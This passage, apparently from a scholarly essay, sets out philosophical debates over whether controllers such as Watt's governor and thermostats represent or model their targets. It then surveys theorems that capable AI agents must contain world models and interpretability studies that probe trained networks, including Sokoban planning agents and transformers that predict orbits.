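Here ψ′ and ψ″ are the angle's rate of change and acceleration, and r is a friction constant. The motion of the arms therefore determines the engine's speed exactly, even while the speed is changing. An observer who measured that motion over time could calculate the speed. But in the simplified equations, the engine's torque depends on the angle alone, so the valve makes no separate use of the rate of change or the acceleration. Bechtel's own standard includes a user, and the valve, as the user, uses only the angle, which lags behind the engine's speed.

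Van Gelder's deepest objection was that the angle and the speed continually determine each other, a relationship too subtle for the concept of representation to capture. Bechtel sees no conflict, since something can stand in for a quantity and also help to change it, as a room thermostat's sensor does. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that most of the discomfort with calling the angle a representation comes instead from the governor's parts acting on each other by force. This seems plausible, because an electronic speedometer connected to a motorised valve could do the same job, and few people would hesitate to say that its signal represented the speed.

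Bechtel concludes that every control system must use representations, because a controller can regulate a plant only if it carries information about the plant or about whatever affects it. Even if this is right, it doesn't give the governor a model, because the angle of its arms stands for the present speed and contains no rule for how the speed will change. Thobani requires a model to be a representation but does not count every representation as a model.

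### A model for the observer

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, show that an observer can nevertheless describe the governor as if it had a predictive model. They use active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which perception and action both reduce the difference between expected and actual sensations. They suppose that the governor observes the angle ψ of its own arms and attributes it to a hidden state x of the engine:

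ψ = x + z

dx/dt = −α·(x − ψ₀) + w

Here ψ₀ is the angle at which the arms settle, and z and w are random terms that express uncertainty. The constant α sets how quickly the hidden state is supposed to return to ψ₀. If α is very large, the expected angle is always ψ₀, and the only way to reduce the prediction error is to act. With suitable choices of the remaining constants, the action a follows

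da/dt = −sin(ψ₀)·(k/I)·(ψ − ψ₀)

where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia. This is the usual equation for changes in the engine's speed near its settled value. Ordinary mechanics and the reduction of prediction errors have turned out to be two descriptions of one machine.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg call it a "category mistake" to look for these equations inside the governor, because the random terms express an observer's uncertainty and the observer assumes the size of α. They compare it to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before being repelled. They also note that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. The choice of constants, much like the block Q in the redrawn controllers, makes the chosen model agree with what the device does anyway.

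This account only partly conflicts with Bechtel's. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg doubt that the governor itself has representations, but allow that talking about representations may help scientists explain it. Bechtel claims that the valve depends on the arms for its connection to the speed, which one can check by disconnecting the arms. Neither side attributes a predictive model to the governor.

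Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg warn that descriptions in terms of prediction error may explain little about minds, because almost any system can be described that way. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) argues that the governor is best thought of as *being* a model from an outside observer's point of view, while a brain may *have* a model that it uses. On this account, the stronger claim that a system has a model is justified if it leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made without it. For the governor, the equations of the pendulum and the engine already provide all the predictions.

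### Whether a simple device can be wrong

A thermometer's mercury column carries information about temperature because warmth reliably makes it rise. The philosopher Fred Dretske based an account of representation on such reliable connections, but they don't obviously allow for error, since a column that represents whatever makes it rise is always right. As Bechtel explains, Dretske and others therefore extended the account to include a representation's function. People selected thermometers for the information they carry about temperature, so the column misrepresents when it occupies a position without carrying that information. The philosopher Ruth Millikan went further and held that something can represent without ever having been right. On her view, if a radiation detector has given only false alarms because there has never been a leak, its alarms still represent leaks.

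It is harder to say exactly what a simple device misrepresents. In a 1986 essay, Dretske discussed marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the Earth's field points these bacteria downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet can steer them up into that water, where they die. We can say either that their magnets misrepresented the direction of safe water or that they correctly indicated a magnetic field that pointed the wrong way. Dretske concluded that a system can clearly be in error only if it has more than one way of detecting the same thing and can learn new ways.

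A thermostat raises the same difficulty. If someone puts a candle under its sensor, the furnace stays off while the room gets cold. The sensor's reading is accurate for the air around it but not for the room, and only the thermostat's purpose gives us a reason to say that it represents the room. Bechtel appeals to purpose in a similar way for cells in a frog's retina that respond to small moving blobs. Researchers call these cells bug detectors because the way the frog responds suits catching bugs. In the 2011 paper, Bechtel no longer requires a selection history and relies instead on what a part currently does in a control system.

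The integrator has an advantage over the thermometer because it stores a value for the heat the room needs, and a separate error signal shows whether the room has been getting the right amount. When the amount is wrong, the stored value changes until the error is gone. This isn't learning in Dretske's sense, and the room's temperature still reaches the controller by only one route. But the set point, which is part of the loop, determines whether the stored value is right, so one need not ask the designer what the value was for.

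### Five tests

These disputes suggest five tests for whether part of a device is a model of some target. The device's states should correspond to the target's. Changes in the target should tend to cause changes in the device's states. The device should use these states to produce its actions. The states should keep matching the target for a while after the device is cut off from it. Finally, there should be some standard by which the states can be wrong.

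| Device | Target | Corresponds | Depends on target | Used in acting | Runs when cut off | Can be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of two clocks | The other clock | Yes | No | No | Yes | Not about the other clock |
| Rock | Waves | Yes, after grouping | On the first wave only | No | Yes | No |
| Watt's governor | Engine speed | Yes, with a lag | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| On-off thermostat | Room temperature | Loosely | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
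| Integrator | Heat the room needs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 24-hour oscillator | Daily swing in that heat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A clock can be wrong about the time because people use it to tell the time, but it can't be wrong about an unconnected clock in another town. The rock has no use that could make it right or wrong about the waves. If something delayed the waves, the rock would be out of step with them, but nothing would go wrong, because no action depends on the rock.

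The governor works only while the engine turns it. If the drive to the spindle broke, the arms would drop and open the valve fully, as though the engine had stopped, and the engine would race. If the on-off thermostat's sensor stuck at 20°C, the thermostat would leave the furnace on or off, whichever it was, and the room would soon drift out of range. Either device can be wrong when something interferes with its input, but only about present conditions.

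The integrator and the oscillator, by contrast, keep acting usefully when their error signal is stuck at zero, as long as the weather pattern holds. But if the outdoor temperature drops from 0°C to −5°C, the integrator's 2,000 watts are no longer enough, and the room cools towards 15°C. If a daily swing in the weather gives way to steady cold, the oscillator's 24-hour rhythm pushes the room about 4 degrees above and below its average every day. In each case the controller's state was right when the signal froze and became wrong because the weather pattern changed. Only a device whose state carries some expectation about what comes next can make this kind of error, even if the expectation is just that nothing will change, as with the integrator.

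Living things contain oscillators that do the same, and Bechtel uses them as the main example of representation in a control system. Most organisms keep a cycle of roughly 24 hours even in constant conditions. In mammals, a small region of the hypothalamus called the suprachiasmatic nucleus coordinates the cycle. Its cells contain proteins that suppress their own production, so the protein concentrations rise and fall about once a day. When researchers separated such cells from mice, the cells kept oscillating independently, with periods from 21.25 to 26.25 hours.

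Experiments also bear on the other tests. Light reaches the nucleus through a nerve pathway from the eye and resets its rhythm, so the rhythm depends causally on the day outside. Removing the nucleus abolishes an animal's daily rhythms, and a transplant from a donor restores many of them. If the donor is a mutant with a different period, the recipient's behaviour follows the donor's period, which is strong evidence that the body uses this clock to time its activity. The clock can also be wrong, as it is after a long flight across time zones. Bechtel allows a controller to run detached from its target for long stretches but not forever, because without any active coupling it would not represent the target at all. The two clocks in different towns are disqualified for the same reason.

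The five tests measure whether something is a model, but not how much it models. With its sensor frozen, a thermostat with an integrator and a 24-hour oscillator can supply the heat the room needs tomorrow if the weather repeats and the target is still 20°C. But it can't work out how cold the room would get if the heater stayed off until noon. That depends on how much heat the room stores and how fast it loses heat, and the thermostat contains neither number.

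## Theorems that capable AI agents contain world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that does well enough on enough multi-step goals must hold an accurate world model, whatever its design or training. A thermostat, by contrast, has only one task, which never requires it to predict what would happen if the heater stayed off. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour in general might work as the thermostat does, with agents responding directly to their surroundings because "the world is its own best model". Many later AI systems did learn a wide range of tasks without anyone giving them an explicit model, but any that meet the theorem's conditions must still contain one.

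### Environments, goals and competence

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states. At each step the agent sees the current state s and chooses an action a, and the environment moves to state s′ with probability P_ss′(a). These probabilities never change, the agent always has at least two actions, and it can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions.

Suppose a room is always either cold, comfortable or hot, and an agent turns the heater on or off every hour. When the room is cold, an hour of heating makes it comfortable 70% of the time and otherwise leaves it cold. This 70% is one entry in the room's table of transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of the whole table with bounded error.

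A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be joined into a sequence. A composite goal is a set of these sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. The depth n of a composite goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

The agent is a goal-conditioned policy. It receives the goal and the history so far, and returns an action. For every composite goal of depth up to n, it must satisfy

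P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest possible P(success))

The failure rate δ is a form of regret. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must achieve it at least 30% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent's choices are deterministic, but they don't assume that it plans or has consistent preferences.

### Reading a probability from a first move

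The proof uses goals that force the agent to place a bet. Suppose the agent must heat the cold room on ten separate occasions, and count each time the room becomes comfortable an hour later as a success. For some number k, the goal offers two ways to succeed:

- turn the heater on now, and then have at most k successes in the ten attempts; or
- leave the heater off now, and then have more than k successes.

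The first move is only a marker and doesn't count as an attempt. The agent can take as long as it likes between attempts, and it can always get back to a cold room eventually. The best chance of success therefore depends only on k and the 70%.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best first move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Off |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Off |
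| 7 | 62% | 38% | On |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | On |

An observer who doesn't know the 70% can give the agent the goal for each k from 0 to 10 and record only its first move. An optimal agent switches from "off" to "on" at k = 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10. The estimate happens to be exact, but the agent would make the same first moves for any probability between about 65% and 74%, a range that narrows with more attempts.

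The estimate is less precise for a less competent agent. With δ = 0.5, the agent may choose the less likely branch if that branch is at least half as likely as the other. Either move is then acceptable at k = 6 and k = 7, so the first "on" could come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole table. The agent doesn't have to carry out any of the plans. But the observer has to know in advance that the agent is competent, because the first moves of an incompetent agent don't reveal the true probabilities.

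### How accurate the model must be

For an agent with failure rate δ on goals of depth n > 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Testing N attempts requires a goal of depth n = 2N + 1, so ten attempts need a depth of 21. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.5, the error bound is about 0.2 for ten attempts and 0.01 for 4,200 attempts. For small δ and large n, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus a term of order 1/n.

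The bound tends to zero for any fixed δ below 1, so even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if its failure rate is no higher on very deep goals. But at any finite depth, the model can still be wrong about how often rare events happen. If the heater breaks down in fewer than about 6.7% of attempts, the exact rate doesn't affect which side of any ten-attempt bet is more likely to win. An agent could therefore be optimal on all these bets without knowing whether breakdowns happen once in twenty attempts or once in a million.

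The result is different for agents with only one-step goals, meaning goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent's choices then place no bound on any single transition probability. An agent that turns on the heater to make a cold room comfortable shows only that heating works at least as well as not heating. The chances of success might be 70% with the heater and 10% without it, or 2% and 1%. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, so no pattern of choices can rule out any value for a given probability. The ten-attempt goals avoid this problem because they make the agent compare the chances of two results of the same action, and that action isn't its first move.

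### The experiment and the limits of the proof

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. At a goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. Increasing the depth to 600 lowered these errors only to 0.155 and 0.031, which suggests that most of the remaining error came from what the agents had failed to learn.

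Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate when average regret was low. But Richens and colleagues had built the agents to plan with an explicit world model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices alone when the agent is known to have one. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model has one.

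The proof concerns information in the policy, so a vast lookup table from goals to first moves would satisfy the theorem if its entries were good enough. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model for planning, or what the agent can be said to know. The model they recover describes the actual environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. If one assumes instead that the agent performs well by the standards of its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are correct.

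The goals are also peculiar. An agent could run a household very well without being able to bet correctly on whether more than seven of ten attempts to heat a room will succeed. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small subset of the possible goals and that other sets of simple tasks would probably work too. Some of the 2026 results support this reply.

### Random choices and simpler goals

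Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes the assumption that the agent's choices are deterministic. The observer now records which first move is more probable. The failure rate must be below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin for every first move could still reach half the best possible success rate on these goals, and its choices would reveal nothing. For N attempts the error is at most

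√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

The bound for a random agent still shrinks like 1/√N, but it is weaker than for a deterministic agent. With P = 0.7, ten attempts and δ = 0.2, the bound is 0.37 for a random agent and 0.16 for a deterministic one.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. A bet on ten attempts covers 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure, but two sequences are enough. In one, the agent marks its choice and then has r successes in a row. In the other, it makes the opposite mark and then has s failures in a row. An optimal agent in the heated room prefers three successes to one failure, because 0.7³ = 0.343 is more than 0.3. It prefers one failure to four successes, because 0.7⁴ = 0.240 is less than 0.3. From those two choices, an observer can infer that the probability is between 0.68 and 0.72. For deterministic agents with δ below 1/2,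 the error shrinks in proportion to log N/N. The agent therefore needs to be competent at far fewer goals than in the original theorem, and the observer gets a better estimate.

The third extension drops the assumption that the agent can see the state. The bound for random agents still holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that acts at random will eventually make all the required attempts. It needs knowledge only for its first move, when it bets on how many will succeed. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks alike could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result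 false.

### Average performance, memory and causes

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the guarantee for every goal with a limit on average regret, which allows an agent to fail badly on some goals. The agent may also choose at random. For one setting of a free parameter in the theorem, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

1.73/√N + 1.5·δ̄ + a term of order 1/N

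where δ̄ is the average regret on the betting goals. Deeper goals shrink the other terms but not the one containing δ̄. An average regret of 2% therefore leaves room for an average error of 0.03 at any depth, whereas in the original theorem the bound for a fixed failure rate tends to zero.

When the agent can't see the full state, Nayebi defines the bets by what it will observe, such as whether the thermometer will read at least 20°C after two more hours of heating. An agent with low average regret must usually bet correctly when the odds are clearly different from even. An observer can learn from these bets only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi proves that two environments can have the same optimal bet in every case but different probabilities. To recover the probabilities, the observer has to offer the agent a choice between a bet on the thermometer and a lottery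 with a known chance of winning, and repeat this with different lotteries. The changing price of frost protection had the same role in the illustration of Wentworth's repaired theorem. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent with no regret, the root-mean-square error in the recovered probabilities is at most 0.05.

The agent may also need a memory to bet well. Suppose the thermometer reads 18°C on two occasions, once after someone opened a window and once with everything shut. The chance of reaching 20°C within an hour is 25% with the window open and 75% with it shut. If the agent saw the window open but its memory doesn't distinguish the two histories, it must bet the same way in both, and its regret averages at least one third over the two cases. Nayebi proves a general theorem that an agent with low regret can't have a memory that merges histories which call for opposite, confident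 bets. The theorem doesn't require the agent to remember differences that no bet tests.

Nayebi also asks which causal questions the recovered model can answer. If the agent's choice of action amounts to setting that action from outside, the transition probabilities give the effects of interventions, such as the chance that a cold room becomes comfortable when someone turns on the heater. They don't generally answer counterfactual questions about a particular past hour. Suppose a room becomes comfortable half the time whether or not the heater is on. The outcome might depend only on the sun. Alternatively, the room might become comfortable only with the heater on in half the hours, and only with it off in the other half. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so no level of competence on these goals can distinguish them. But if the heater was on and the room became comfortable,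 it would also have done so with the heater off in the first case and not in the second.

### World models with gaps

The claim that a fixed failure rate eventually forces an accurate model matters only if agents can maintain that rate as goals get deeper. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that they generally can't, because an imperfect agent's failure rate will exceed any fixed bound if it has to repeat a task enough times. For example, an agent that is 95% as successful as the best possible agent at completing a task once is only 49% (0.95¹⁴) as successful at completing it 14 times.

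Their formal result covers deterministic agents without memory, which have a more basic problem than compounding errors. Under a given goal, such an agent always does the same thing in a cold room, so if the room is cold at the start, it can't carry out the instruction "turn the heater on now, then leave it off the next time the room is cold". The agents in the original theorem may remember their history, so the result doesn't rule them out. Compounding errors are still a good reason to expect real agents to fail more often on deeper goals.

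Lu and colleagues therefore certify transitions one at a time. Their goals make the agent bet on exactly r successes or exactly r + 1. For each certified transition with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and for δ below 1/2, the error is at most

1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

At P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the newer bound is 0.032 for 100 attempts, compared with 0.048 from the original theorem. For 1,000 attempts, the newer bound is 0.027, while the original theorem gives a tighter bound of 0.015. The newer bound is tighter when the failure rate is low and the number of attempts is moderate.

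Certification requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it. The algorithm finds the range of probabilities consistent with the agent's choices and certifies the transition if the true value lies in that range. It therefore selects the transitions on which the agent's choices agree with reality, which explains why the recovered estimates are accurate there. The algorithm can be used to audit an agent in a known environment, but not to learn about an unknown one.

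The audit can still be useful. Lu and colleagues built agents that planned with incomplete models of a 625-position maze. An agent fetched a key and opened a door by a nearly optimal route when the researchers placed them at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

They also prove that the agent's policy can't replace the external check. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same policy performs well on them. An observer who sees only the policy therefore can't tell whether the agent is incompetent or is acting competently for an imagined environment. Virgo and colleagues accept a similar ambiguity in their theorem about regulators.

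### One reward instead of many goals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, start with an agent that has a single task. Each state has a fixed reward, the rewards are not all equal, and the agent maximises its total, discounted or average reward over time. The agent sees the full state, has no memory, chooses deterministically and is exactly optimal. An observer initially considers all transition tables equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal.

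With n states and m actions there are mⁿ possible policies. (Here n is the number of states, not the depth of a goal.) Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, and ties are so rare that they have no effect on the calculation. Learning the optimal policy leaves the observer with a fraction 1/mⁿ of the possibilities, which is a gain of

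n·log₂ m bits

For 100 states and 4 actions this is 200 bits, whatever the reward. Writing down the policy, a list of 100 choices among 4 actions, also takes 200 bits. Under these assumptions, then, the whole policy is information about the environment.

That is very little compared with a full world model. An environment of this size has 39,600 independent transition probabilities, so the policy provides about 0.005 bits for each. The information consists of comparisons between actions, not estimates of their effects, which is why the result can hold even for an agent that looks only one step ahead, provided it might start in any state. Such an agent's choices rule out some tables of transition probabilities, but one-step goals place no bound on any single probability.

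The figure also depends on what the observer knew beforehand. Someone who knew nothing about heaters could learn from an optimal thermostat's rule that heating helps when the room is cold, while an engineer would learn nothing new. Harwood and colleagues extend the result to other starting beliefs that treat the actions alike, which excludes the engineer's. They leave three cases for later work: imperfect agents, agents with memory and agents that choose at random.

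### Comparison with the internal model principle

Nayebi describes the internal model principle as a formal version, for linear control, of the good regulator theorem's claim that a regulator must model the system it regulates. This conflates the plant with the exosystem, which is what the linear principle requires a controller to model. The theorems about agents concern how the environment responds to actions, which in the heated room includes how the room responds to the heater.

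The two results also differ in the performance they require. The internal model principle applies to a controller with one fixed task, bringing the error to zero, and the controller needs a model because it must do this exactly and robustly. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the agent can fail often but still needs a model because it must handle many different goals.

Having many goals isn't enough, however. A thermostat with a dial accepts many set points, and an integrator can reach each of them even if it starts with the wrong amount of heat, because it adjusts the heat in response to the error. The betting goals don't allow this. The agent has to commit to a plan before its first attempt, so feedback comes too late to help it choose the plan, though it can still help the agent carry it out.

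These theorems also assume that the agent can get from any state of the environment to any other, which an exosystem doesn't easily allow. If the weather counts as part of the environment's state, a repeating daily cycle might satisfy this assumption, since the agent can wait for night, but a constant disturbance can't, because no sequence of heating decisions changes a steady 0°C outside into a steady −5°C. The assumption therefore excludes the case that calls for an integrator, the simplest internal model.

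The theorem also doesn't apply if each steady outdoor temperature is treated as a separate environment, because the thermostat would then have to succeed in many environments, while the theorem is about many goals in one environment. Richens and colleagues compare their result with an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent that adapts to changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting to such changes is closer to robustness in control theory, but the model it requires is again more than a generator of disturbances.

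"Contain" also has a different meaning in each kind of theorem. In the linear theory, the model is a part of the controller, which an experimenter can look for by disconnecting the sensor. In the theorem about agents, the model is information that an observer can recover from the agent's choices. That information must be somewhere in the internal activity that produces the choices, but the proof doesn't show where or in what form, and finding out requires evidence from inside the network.

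### What a thermostat fails to satisfy

The table shows which of the main assumptions the on-off thermostat and the thermostat with an integrator each meet. Steady weather counts as part of the environment.

| Assumption | Theorem | On-off thermostat | Thermostat with an integrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The error tends to zero | Internal model principle | No | Yes |
| It still does after small changes to the room | Internal model principle | No | Yes |
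| The agent sees the environment's full state | World-model theorem of 2025 | No | No |
| Actions can lead from any state to any other | World-model theorem of 2025 | No | No |
| The agent accepts multi-step goals | World-model theorem of 2025 | No | No |
| Its success rate is close enough to the best on all of them | World-model theorem of 2025 | No | No |

Cifuentes removes the need to see the full state, but not the other three requirements in the 2025 theorem.

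One of the betting goals shows why they matter. Suppose the on-off thermostat is in the simplified room, where the weather isn't part of the state, and the room starts cold. The thermostat turns the heater on for every k because it responds only to temperature and can't receive the goal. At k = 0, turning the heater on is a bet that all ten attempts at heating will fail, which has a chance of about six in a million, so the opposite bet is almost certain to win. An observer who wrongly assumed that the thermostat was competent would conclude that heating a cold room never makes it comfortable, when it does so 70% of the time. The procedure doesn't reveal a model in the thermostat, because the thermostat's choices don't depend on the bet.

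A competent agent in the same room can also fail to meet the assumptions of the internal model principle. The room responds to heating at random, so even the best agent occasionally lapses and must keep reacting to what it observes. The principle therefore implies nothing about what this agent contains. The 2025 theorem rests on different assumptions and needs its own proof. Control theorists' success with integrators is therefore not evidence that AI agents have world models, nor does a proof about AI agents show that a thermostat contains a model of the room.

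Neither theorem applies to some devices. The thermostat that accepts requests such as "22°C by seven o'clock" depends on how quickly the room warms, which is information an integrator doesn't need. But meeting a deadline doesn't require the error to tend to zero, and the goals in the 2025 theorem contain no clock times. Showing that this thermostat must have a model of the room would require a separate argument based on its task.

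## Looking for world models inside trained networks

AI papers usually mention the theorems about general agents in a sentence or two, as a reason to build world models. For example, the Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that predicts what a terminal, a search engine or a phone screen will show after an agent acts on it. In its introduction, the paper cites Richens and colleagues as proving that any agent able to generalise across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. It then says that the environments in which language agents work still lack a general-purpose world model, and that research has focused almost entirely on choosing actions.

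Both statements can be true if today's agents aren't general enough for the theorem to apply, or if "world model" means different things in the two paragraphs. In the theorem, it means information that an observer can recover from the agent's choices, and a capable enough agent has that information however it was trained. The Qwen team wants a network that outputs predictions. The theorem gives no reason to train one, but the team's own results do, because agents did better on seven benchmarks after a first stage of training on next-state prediction.

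*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) is more careful, noting that the results hold under formal assumptions about the goals and environments an agent can solve, but it still concludes that world models are "thus a cornerstone of intelligence". Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that the term now covers learned simulators, video generators and even ordinary policies, which can be regarded as containing an implicit model. In this broad sense, almost any competent system has a world model. The stronger claim that some internal state represents part of the environment, and that the system uses this state to choose its actions, requires evidence from inside the network.

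### Probes and interventions

A neural network turns its input into successive lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate classifier that researchers train to read some variable off those activations. Suppose a network controls the heated room, and researchers want to know whether it registers an open window. They record its activations in a few thousand situations, label each recording "open" or "shut", and fit a linear probe, which gives each class k the score

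score_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights. If the class with the higher score is usually correct for new recordings, the activations carry information about the window.

The probe might have computed the answer from raw data that the network merely passes along, so researchers also train a probe on the network's input and compare the two probes. The network might also carry the information without using it. To test whether it uses the information, researchers intervene by changing the activations and watching the behaviour. Adding the probe's weights for "open" to the activations pushes them towards the pattern that normally goes with an open window. If the network then turns up the heat although the window is shut, its choice of action depends on that pattern. Researchers have combined probes and interventions to look for world models since a 2022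 study of a network that predicted moves in the board game Othello.

Even a perfect probe of the present state doesn't show whether the network correctly predicts how that state will change. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) demonstrate this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* with a simulated pole that a planner must swing upright by moving a cart. They gave the planner an exact description of the state but added errors to its predictions of what would happen next. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the planner's reward fell as the errors grew.

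### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from reward alone over 250 million moves. Its training was model-free, meaning that it did not require the network to predict the next board. The network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board, and it runs three rounds of calculation before each move.

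Bush and colleagues guessed which variables a planner would need. These included the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square, if it ever does, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square. Linear probes that read only the 32 activations for one square predicted both variables far better than probes that read the board itself. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, the routes that the probes decoded grew closer over those steps to the ones it later took.

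For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, 200 for the agent's own path and 200 for the path of a box. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with these weights and with random ones.

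| Route changed | Weights added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The result for boxes in the first layer is fairly weak because the random weights worked surprisingly often and their success varied greatly from one set to another. The other results leave little doubt that the agent acts on the information the probes detect.

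But the plan that the probes read covers only what the agent intends to do and where that will move the boxes. A world model should also cover actions the agent doesn't intend. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for this knowledge in the weights of a similar agent. They found that 59 of its 96 channels store intended moves (a channel holds one activation for each square). The weights between these channels extend a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. For example, if the plan is to push a box right from one square, the weights activate the square to its right, where the push would put the box. Walls produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase it, so that another can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the weights contain part of a model of how moves change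 the board.

They also tested whether the agent relies on these channels. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%. Changing the channels directly also redirected the agent more reliably than adding weights from probes. Direct changes produced a chosen alternative move 86.3% of the time for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent's own channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% with probes. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes also picking up channels that only correlate with the plan.

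This is the clearest evidence so far that an agent can acquire a usable model without anyone building one in. The agent traces routes internally and drops blocked ones before it moves, much as Craik suggested an organism might. Four more training runs gave similar results. However, Sokoban has very few rules, and this network has separate activations for each square of the board, which makes a map-like model easy to learn and to find. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

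### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) obtained the opposite result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, with a network that predicts very accurately. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

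In Newton's mechanics, a planet's motion follows from its state, which consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. To test whether the network relies on this state when it learns something new, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on 100 small artificial tasks whose answers were simple functions of the state, then examined its answers on new cases. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

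They then trained the network to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance. When the search was run on a comparison model that received the true state, it found Newton's law every time.

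Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own unrelated code, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not compute the force. Liu and colleagues instead trained networks on plain coordinates, with some noise added to keep small errors from building up. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see:

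| Past positions visible | Fit of probes for the force (R²) | Fit of probes for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

R² is the share of a quantity's variation that the probe accounts for. Liu and colleagues call the network with two positions Newtonian because it seems to calculate the force and take one step. They call the network with a hundred positions Keplerian because it seems to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue it. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions.

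These results confirm that accurate prediction doesn't require Newton's laws, but they overturn the idea that a transformer can't learn them. The evidence for a Newtonian network is less direct than the evidence for plans in Sokoban, though, because it comes from probes without interventions. For a planet of unit mass and a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × (present position) − (previous position) + force × Δt²

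A network that encodes the last two positions and its prediction of the next also encodes the force linearly, even if it never uses the force to make the prediction.

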